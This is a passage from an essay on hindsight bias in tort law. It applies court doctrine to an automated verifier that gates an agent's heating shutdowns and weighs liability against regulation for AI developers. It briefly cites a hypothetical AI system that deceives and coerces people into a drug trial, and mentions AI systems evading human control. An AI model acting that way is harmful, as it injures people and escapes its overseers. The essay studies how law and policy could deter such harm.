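The experiment also does not show that participants in the hearing condition were right, because the bridge was fictional and there was no true probability against which to check either group. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that people may underestimate the risk of things that have not happened yet, which they call a foresight bias. The law nevertheless uses foresight as its standard.

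### Jurors compared with judges

Hastie and Viscusi, in *What Juries Can't Do Well*, made a similar comparison with 277 citizens and 95 state judges. A federal safety board had ordered a railway to stop running trains over a stretch of track until it made repairs. In the foresight version, participants decided whether to lift the order. In the hindsight version, a train had derailed and polluted a river, and participants decided whether the railway should pay punitive damages.

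| | Citizens, before | Citizens, after | Judges, before | Judges, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided against the railway | 33% | 67% | 15% | 25% |
| Average estimate of the risk of a serious accident | 34% | 59% | 20% | 36% |

Hastie and Viscusi concluded that judges rather than juries should decide on punitive damages. Lempert (1999), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, replied that the experiment could not support this conclusion, because the two groups had read different cases. The foresight group read that derailments usually do little damage and that often only one car in a train of about a hundred carries detergent. The hindsight group did not get this information. They read that detergent from a punctured tank had devastated a trout hatchery and that the railway had already been found negligent. Even people with no hindsight bias might have answered the two versions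 differently.

Lempert also doubted that the judges had resisted hindsight better. Their average estimate of the risk rose by 16 percentage points, an increase of 80%. Among citizens answering as jurors, it rose by 19 points, or 51%. The judges differed mainly in starting from a lower estimate. They had all signed up for a course in law and economics, so they may have been friendlier to business than most judges. Exxon, which faced a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, had helped pay for the study. Lempert thought this funding called for careful scrutiny, but he based his criticism on the study's design.

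Later experiments with judges have given mixed results. Wittlin's *Hindsight Evidence* describes a study in which 900 American judges were just as likely to approve a police search whether or not they knew what it had turned up. In another study, judges who learned how an appeal had ended overestimated how well they could have predicted the result.

In 2016 Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan published an experiment in which 84 German judges considered a case of criminal negligence with or without knowing its outcome. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports that the judges who knew the outcome found the harm more foreseeable and were therefore more likely to find negligence. The judges were young, with one to eight years of experience, but they decided such cases professionally. Giving a case to a judge instead of a jury may reduce hindsight bias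 in some tasks, but not reliably.

### A flood as evidence of carelessness

Bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do, so a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision and can justify a change of mind after an accident. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, complained that legal commentators had failed to separate this rational use of outcomes from hindsight bias, and Wittlin builds a general theory on the distinction.

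Suppose the heating agent's logs are lost, and nobody knows whether the heating was on when the pipe burst. Leaving it off would have been careless, and landlords like this one are careless on 20% of such nights. Floods follow on 3% of the careless nights and 2% of the careful ones. A thousand nights then divide up as follows:

| | Flood | No flood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Careless** | 6 | 194 | 200 |
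| **Careful** | 16 | 784 | 800 |
| **Total** | 22 | 978 | 1,000 |

Six of the 22 floods follow carelessness, so a juror who learns of the flood should raise their estimate of the probability of carelessness from 20% to about 27%. Staying at 20% would ignore relevant evidence, and jumping to 60% would give it too much weight.

The probability of carelessness that jurors start from matters a great deal. Some scholars, including Judge Posner, think a fair juror should begin every civil case at even odds. If jurors did this and then counted the flood as evidence, they would reach 60%, which would be enough for every flooded tenant to prove carelessness without calling a witness. Wittlin would have jurors start from how common carelessness is and then take the injury into account.

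An outcome is evidence only about facts. In Wittlin's example, a father bets half of his children's savings on black at roulette. The chance of losing is 52.6% wherever the ball lands, so the result should not affect whether the bet is judged prudent. Similarly, if the logs survive and show that the heating was off, and everyone accepts the figures of 3% and 2%, the flood is no longer evidence of anything relevant to carelessness, and jurors only have to judge whether the risk was worth taking.

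If the experts disagree about the risk, the flood becomes relevant again. Suppose the landlord's expert puts the risk with the heating off at 3% and the tenant's expert puts it at 6%. A flood is twice as likely if the tenant's expert is right, so jurors who had found the two equally credible should now think the 6% estimate twice as likely to be correct as the 3% one.

Courts do not draw this line consistently. In *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat. A federal appeals court held that the jury should not hear that the driver was unarmed, because the officer could not have known it. The dissenting judges thought this fact could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. Wittlin's theory supports the dissenters to the extent that an unarmed man is less likely to have moved as if he were drawing a gun.

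### Accidents that speak for themselves

Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", a jury may infer negligence from the accident itself, without evidence of a particular careless act. The accident must be of a type that ordinarily happens because someone in the defendant's position was negligent. Courts have applied the doctrine to surgical sponges left inside patients, cars that run off empty roads and livestock that escape onto public streets.

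An ordinary flood would not qualify, since 16 of the 22 floods in the example follow careful conduct. Suppose, however, that a plumber finds that the pipe froze, which happens on 2% of careless nights and 0.1% of careful ones. In a thousand nights, that makes 4 frozen pipes after carelessness and 0.8 after care, so the probability of carelessness is about 83%. If the plumber instead finds a corroded joint, the remaining floods are 2 after carelessness and 15.2 after care, and the probability falls to 12%, below the initial 20%.

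The type of accident can therefore matter more than its severity. Wittlin compares a sponge left in a patient's abdomen with a fatal heart attack after surgery. The sponge may do far less harm, but it is much stronger evidence of malpractice, because heart attacks also follow careful operations.

The doctrine began in the nineteenth century, when claimants could not obtain a defendant's records. Allowing the inference pressured the defendant to produce them. A landlord with logs showing that the heating was on would still have a strong reason to bring them to court if the jury could otherwise infer that it was off.

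### How courts limit hindsight

Psychologists have had some success reducing hindsight bias by having people write down how events could have ended differently, but Rachlinski (1998) concluded in *A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight* that nobody had found a way to eliminate it. In his later article, he argues that courts have mostly stopped trying to get an unbiased estimate from jurors. Instead, courts withhold some information from jurors or apply a standard that existed before the accident.

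For example, if the landlord insulates the pipe after the flood, the tenant normally cannot use the repair to prove that the landlord had been careless. Courts also refuse to let a suit proceed if the only evidence of negligence is a bad outcome, except under *res ipsa loquitur*.

Compliance with a custom or safety regulation that existed before the accident is evidence of reasonable care. A doctor who followed the prevailing medical custom is not liable for malpractice. The business judgment rule goes further and protects company directors from liability for decisions that were merely negligent. A failed investment easily looks foolish afterwards, and judges do not trust themselves or a jury to reconstruct how it looked when it was made.

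Rachlinski points out that courts applying these rules may overcorrect by excluding useful evidence, and that a warning about hindsight can become an excuse for dismissing claims that judges dislike. He also finds an exception in the law of trusts, where courts have judged trustees' investments harshly after losses. Judges usually decide these cases without a jury, and he suspects that they notice hindsight bias more readily in jurors than in themselves.

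A split trial would address the bias more directly, because the jury would decide whether the landlord had been careless before it heard about the flood. Courts often try liability separately from damages, but Kamin and Rachlinski knew of no court that had split a trial to hide the accident itself. Hiding it would be hard, because jurors would wonder why anyone was suing. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest a more practical version for medical cases, giving the expert witness only the information the doctor had at the time.

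### The nights that never reach a court

A verifier cannot suffer from hindsight bias about tonight's shutdown, but it also has nothing like the plumber's report.

The people who build the world model may err in the opposite direction. They are in the position of Kamin and Rachlinski's planning committee and may share its foresight bias, if there is one. Hastie and Viscusi add that people tend to ignore or underestimate risks that nobody has named, such as "all other factors" that could make a shuttle launch fail. Civil engineers have a crude remedy. According to Rachlinski, they estimate the support a building needs and multiply it by a safety factor of three to eight. The designers of a verifier could do the same with the risk of a flood, but it would then block more safe updates.

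Courts and verifiers also judge different sets of cases. Hastie and Viscusi imagine a four-cell table that sorts cases by whether someone took enough precautions and whether harm followed. A tort trial concerns a single case that, at least according to the claimant, belongs in the cell with too few precautions and a harmful outcome. In the heating example, that excludes the 978 nights without a flood, which the verifier also has to judge. Most of the 22 floods never reach a trial either, because the parties settle or the tenant does not sue.

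Floods followed 16 of the 800 careful nights (2%) and 6 of the 200 careless ones (3%). Someone who studied only the floods could conclude that care is useless or even dangerous, because 16 of the 22 followed careful conduct. Court files do not contain the total numbers of careful and careless nights, so a world model cannot take its probabilities from those files.

Courts also see only one side of many trade-offs. In *Carroll v. Otis Elevator* (1990), a shop assistant was hurt when someone, probably a child, pressed the bright red emergency button on an escalator. Judge Frank Easterbrook observed that the injured passenger appears in court as "a person, not a probability". The jury does not see the people who would be hurt if the button were harder to find. A verifier can weigh both groups equally if the specification counts both kinds of injury.

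The verifier's records also have a gap, because if it blocks every shutdown in a hard frost, nobody finds out how many of those nights would have ended in a flood. A dry night after an approved shutdown is weak evidence that the approval was right. In the example, learning that the flat stayed dry lowers the probability of carelessness only from 20% to 19.8%.

### Rules written after an incident

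Hindsight bias can return when engineers revise the specification after a flood. They then know the outcome, as the participants who heard the trial did, and may ban a shutdown they would have approved before the flood.

They should learn something from the flood. How much depends on what they knew before, as two of Lempert's examples show. Estimates of the danger of launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather were probably far more accurate after it exploded, because there had been so little experience to go on. By contrast, if doctors have given a vaccine 20 million times, with one serious reaction in every 50,000 doses, they have already seen 400 reactions. One more should hardly change the estimate.

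The heating agent's case may be closer to the vaccine's. If its records contain 1,000 nights with the heating off and 30 floods, one more such night with a flood raises the estimated risk from 3% to 3.1%. If the engineers, shaken by the flood, instead triple their estimate of the risk a shutdown adds, from one percentage point to three, the estimated extra loss rises from $200 to $600, given a loss of $20,000 per flood. The verifier then starts to block updates that would cost $250 to postpone.

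Postponing one update across 2,000 buildings then costs $500,000 and prevents about 20 floods, which would have cost $400,000. A jury that made the same mistake would have held one landlord liable for one flood.

The engineers can guard against hindsight better than a jury can, because the verifier recorded its estimate before the flood, so nobody has to reconstruct it from memory. They can also use uninformed experts. Before changing the rule, they could give colleagues the records of twenty nights, including the one that ended in a flood, and ask which shutdowns they would have allowed. To judge the old decision, the colleagues should see only what the agent knew at the time. To write the new rule, they also need any facts about the building discovered through the flood, such as a missing length of insulation, but they can be given those facts without being told that a flood occurred.

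## Correcting a wrong decision

The verifier will sometimes permit a shutdown that floods a flat, or refuse one that would have done no damage, however carefully the engineers revise their rule. Suppose an update is due in all 2,000 buildings and nobody has surveyed the pipes. The verifier therefore uses the average expected loss of $200 for each building, although all of the added risk comes from the one in ten with a pipe along an outside wall.

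If postponing the update costs $250, the verifier permits every shutdown, and about 60 flats flood instead of 40. If postponing costs $150, it refuses every shutdown, including those in the 1,800 buildings with indoor pipes, where postponing protects nobody and costs $270,000 in total.

The flooded tenants know that something went wrong, but the 1,800 landlords don't know that they were refused needlessly, because their flats would look just as dry if the refusal had prevented a flood. When a court errs, by contrast, the losing party has a reason to appeal.

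### Damages, appeal and insurance

If a court awards money to the wrong person, a later judgment can order it returned. In July 1976 a glass bathtub door shattered and badly cut a New York tenant, Vincent Trimarco. A jury put his damages at $400,000 and deducted 40% for his own carelessness. An appeals court then dismissed his claim. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters*, New York's highest court found that he had enough evidence of negligence. It also found that the trial judge should not have let jurors consider a statute that did not cover his door, so it ordered a new trial on fault but kept the $400,000 figure.

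That correction took almost six years, and appeals don't catch every mistake. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants to use tort law against catastrophic AI risk, says in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that judges overturn a jury's award only if no reasonable jury could have reached it.

Insurance makes the remaining mistakes easier to bear. If a jury wrongly blames the landlord for a flood, his insurer pays, and the cost is spread over everyone who buys similar cover. Shavell points out that liability also works as insurance for victims. However, policies do not cover intentional torts, and money cannot make up for every loss. Weil notes that American awards for a death usually leave out the value of the victim's life to the victim.

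Still, the court's mistake does not cause the injury, which happened before anyone sued. If a verifier wrongly permits a shutdown, and water then reaches the electrics and kills a tenant, reversing the decision later cannot help her.

### Radios on tugboats

Courts also correct the law itself while deciding who pays for a past accident. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and the last barge behind each tug sank off New Jersey.

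The weather bureau broadcast two forecasts a day, and the evening one predicted stronger winds than the morning one. Four other tows had already taken shelter, partly because of the morning forecast. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* missed both forecasts because the only radios aboard belonged to the crews and did not work.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held the tugs' owner liable for not providing working radio receivers, though no statute required them and only one shipping line supplied them to its tugs. Hand held that a whole industry may lag behind what care requires. He also denied that there was any custom against radios, since "some had them, some did not", so he was siding with the more careful part of a divided industry. The barges had also been unfit for the voyage, so each tug was liable for only half the loss of its barge.

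It is debatable whether this was fair to the owner, who learned of the duty only after the barges had sunk. The duty to take reasonable care was not new, and the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have sought shelter if he had received such a forecast. But Hand wrote that a receiver "can now be got at small cost" without discussing what one cost in 1928. A court could require a new precaution only for future voyages, but then the cargo owners would bear their loss, and others in their position would have little reason to sue.

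New York's statute required safety glass in bathroom enclosures installed from July 1973 onward. Trimarco's bathtub door was older, but the court held that a jury could still find the landlord careless for keeping the old glass in 1976, because safety glass had become cheap and common by then. The landlord could look up the date when the statutory rule took effect, but the standard of reasonable care gave no date by which he had to replace the existing door.

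A revised specification, like the statute, applies only from the time it is changed. If the engineers add a rule that the agent must drain exposed pipes before a shutdown, last week's shutdown does not become a violation. The landlord may still lose in court over last week's flood. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, note that courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. The engineers also have to decide what happens to permissions the verifier has already granted, such as a shutdown approved for next Tuesday. Without a recheck, those permissions would remain in place, like the old glass door.

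### What a verifier can borrow from courts

The operator could find needless refusals by recording every decision with the estimated risk and the version of the specification, then surveying a random sample of the refused buildings. In a sample of 50, about 45 would have indoor pipes.

This would show that every building is worth surveying. If a survey costs $100 and only one building in ten then has to wait, the average cost is $115 when postponing costs $150 and $125 when it costs $250. Without surveys, the average cost is $150 if the verifier refuses every shutdown and $200 if it permits them all.

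Judges usually explain their rulings, so the losing side knows what to challenge. A verifier could also explain its refusals, for example, "The pipe may run along an outside wall, and the expected loss of $200 exceeds the $150 cost of waiting." The landlord can then order a survey or pay $40 to have the pipe drained, but he wouldn't know to do either if the verifier gave no reason.

He also needs someone to hear his objections. In court, an appeal goes to different judges. Similarly, the person who grants exceptions should not be the one who wants the update installed. Whoever grants an exception should record the reason and set a date for it to expire, or exceptions may gradually replace the rule.

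Courts revise the law when a case happens to reach them, whereas a verifier's operator can revise its rules on a schedule, for example every spring, when the winter's flood records are complete. This makes the rules less dependent on the most recent flood. The operator can still suspend a dangerous permission immediately and wait until spring to revise the permanent rule.

### Shavell's four determinants

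Economists of law have long debated whether to rely on correction afterwards or control in advance. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) gave four factors for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. A compulsory verifier would be a form of regulation.

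Liability is favoured when private parties understand a risk better than regulators do, because it lets those parties choose the precautions. AI developers know much more about their systems than any government agency does. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, adds that nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe, so a regulator cannot prescribe a method, but developers who expect to pay for harm will look for one. This works only if developers understand what they might have to pay for. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026), points out that some of the worst risks, such as AI systems that evade human control, are still poorly understood.

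Injurers who cannot pay in full are "judgment proof", the subject of Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Kovac (2021), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards*, applies the idea to AI as a reason for safety regulation. Ramakrishnan gives an example of a developer worth $5 billion whose system might cause $200 billion of damage:

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's expected payment |
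|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is clearly best for society. Under strict liability, the developer's own total is lowest with the basic one, at $60 million.

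Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives better incentives because a careful developer can escape liability altogether, but these figures only partly support that. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer pays $50 million for it and chooses it over the basic one. If the court would accept only the comprehensive programme, the developer would choose to be careless, because that costs $60 million and the comprehensive programme costs $200 million. A regulator could instead require the comprehensive programme.

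The third determinant also favours control in advance. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that someone whose bank login is stolen with the help of an AI system may never learn that AI was involved. Ramakrishnan adds that this problem can reward riskier behaviour. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can log misuse, while one that publishes the model's weights leaves victims with less evidence of which model the attacker used. Signed records like Audita's help only if the agents involved keep them.

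Liability used to be cheaper to administer than inspection in many everyday settings, since a court works only when someone sues, while an inspector has to visit everyone. Automation can reverse this. Checking 2,000 buildings on each of 150 winter nights takes 300,000 checks. At one cent each, they cost $3,000, probably less than one contested lawsuit. Writing and auditing the specification costs far more, but the operator does not have to repeat this every night. For the most capable models, only a handful of companies need supervision, though evaluating a new model is much harder than checking a boiler.

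### Using liability and regulation together

The two systems have different weaknesses, so combining them often works better than choosing one. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) explains this with a model in which a regulator cannot tell dangerous companies from safer ones and has to set one standard for all. Companies know how much harm they could do, but they take too little care because victims may not sue or the company may be unable to pay.

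Suppose a company that spends *x* thousand dollars on safety has an accident with probability 1/*x*. An accident would cause $100,000 of harm at half the companies and $900,000 at the others. If *h* is the harm in thousands of dollars, the total cost *x* + *h*/*x* is lowest when *x* = √*h*, so companies in the first group should spend $10,000 and those in the second $30,000. The best single spending standard for all the companies, based on the average harm of $500,000, is about $22,400.

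If victims sue only 64% of the time, companies that face liability alone count only 64% of the harm and spend $8,000 and $24,000. The average cost per company, including expected harm, is then:

| Policy | Victims sue 64% of the time | Victims sue 16% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal spending by each company | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Liability alone | $41,000 | $58,000 |
| One standard alone | $44,700 | $44,700 |
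| Both | $40,750 | $44,700 |

In the first column, the best standard to combine with liability is only $10,000. It raises spending at the safer companies, while the threat of lawsuits keeps the dangerous ones spending $24,000. In the second column, liability is too weak to help, and the regulator has to return to a standard of $22,400.

Shavell's argument depends on injurers who escape suit or cannot pay. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion by considering companies that do not know what level of care a court will require. Suppose a company is taking the ideal amount of care, so that spending another dollar would reduce expected harm by exactly a dollar. If it has a 50% chance of being found careless, that reduction is worth only 50 cents to the company. But the extra dollar also makes it less likely to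 be found careless. If expected harm is $200 and the dollar lowers that chance by one percentage point, the company gains another $2, for a total of $2.50, and will take too much care. If the dollar lowers the chance by only a tenth of a point, the company gains another 20 cents, for a total of 70 cents, and will take too little.

A very unpredictable legal standard therefore tends to produce too little care, because spending a little more on precautions hardly affects the verdict. Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering as an example of a technology with an uncertain legal standard, and advanced AI is probably another. They show that a safety standard set in advance can correct the problem, and that this standard should be lower when liability also applies than when it is used alone. A verifier used alongside liability can therefore enforce a minimum that leaves out some of what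 reasonable care requires. But if liability is too weak to affect behavior, as it may be for a catastrophe, the minimum has to cover everything reasonable care requires.

Companies that have passed the check may still object to being sued. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that when society gains more from an innovation than the innovator does, complying with a safety standard should sometimes rule out liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty. Weil wants legislation to state that safety rules do not displace tort claims. While specifications are incomplete, reducing penalties seems wiser than ruling out liability, because a developer that discovered a danger the rule had missed would still have some financial reason to fix it.

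### Paying for a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil thinks liability can deal with a disaster too large for anyone to pay for if courts charge developers for the risk when something smaller goes wrong. He imagines an AI system that deceives and coerces people into joining a drug trial, where 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. If deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims would receive a further $20 million in punitive damages.

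Weil acknowledges several obstacles. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, though legislatures could change that. Constitutional limits make courts wary of awards many times larger than the compensation, and here the ratio is 200 to 1. A jury would also have to estimate the risk of something that never happened. Weil replies that a regulator has to make the same estimate earlier, without the evidence a failure provides.

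The proposal also works only if smaller accidents come first, as Weil concedes. If only one such deployment in ten leads to a smaller accident, a developer facing a $2 billion award would expect to pay $200 million, a tenth of the expected cost. The award would have to be $20 billion to cover the full amount. Weil says insurance policies currently reach only about $10 billion, so an award meant to charge for an unpayable disaster could also be too large to pay. He would also require developers to buy insurance before deployment, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. Insurers would then have to judge the system in advance, which Weil calls a hybrid of liability and regulation.

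Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse. If a developer tests for a danger and finds it, plaintiffs can use the results to prove causation or to show that the company knew, so it may be legally safer not to test. This matters more for AI than for most products because society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks. A company already facing a ruinous claim may also take bigger risks, since it has little left to lose.

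Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about which kind of liability to use. Weil favours strict liability, partly because a court may be unable to identify a reasonable precaution against behaviour that scientists cannot yet predict. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a system can itself be careless, and that courts often relax the proof of causation when carelessness is clear, as in *Zuchowicz*. Strict liability would not remove companies' reluctance to investigate either, because evidence that a product causes harm costs a company even more when fault is irrelevant.

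Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to discover and disclose the harm they cause, or that do not employ independent investigators. But he doubts that any change to liability will be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks under independent supervision. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature, but he changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging.

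His point about evidence is persuasive and applies to verifiers too. The logs that help engineers improve the rule can also help the tenant's lawyer, so if logging is optional, a cautious landlord may turn it off. Weil's proposal could still help with failures that give some warning, but it is a weak defence against a first accident that is also the worst.

### Dividing the questions

Checking in advance is most valuable when an injury would be irreversible, too expensive for anyone to compensate, or impossible for victims to trace to its cause. Someone must also be able to state the condition precisely enough to check. Review afterwards suits smaller losses that depend on local facts, and it can identify precautions nobody had thought of. Some questions, such as how much a tenant lost, cannot be answered until the harm has happened.

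Any such division is provisional, so the operator or regulator should decide beforehand what would count against it:

| Question | When to settle it | Sign that this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Will the pipe stay above freezing? | In advance | Caretakers approve nearly every exception, and no pipe freezes |
| Was it careless not to drain the pipe? | Afterwards | The same omission appears in one claim after another |
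| Who pays for the damage? | Afterwards | Losses exceed what the landlord and the insurer can pay |
| Can a new AI model help someone make a biological weapon? | In advance, with independent testers | Testers keep missing abilities that users find after release |

If caretakers approve nearly every exception, the check is probably too strict, and a person's judgment could replace it in those cases. If courts keep hearing cases about the same missing precaution, the engineers know enough to add it to the specification.

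The number of floods is a less reliable sign. The verifier's estimates imply about 60 floods in 2,000 approved shutdowns, and if floods were independent, more than 80 would be very unlikely. But one cold spell can burst many pipes at once, so the engineers should check the weather before concluding that the model is wrong. A winter with few floods may mean that the rule is good, or that the verifier rejected almost every shutdown. To find out which, somebody has to survey the buildings where shutdowns were rejected.
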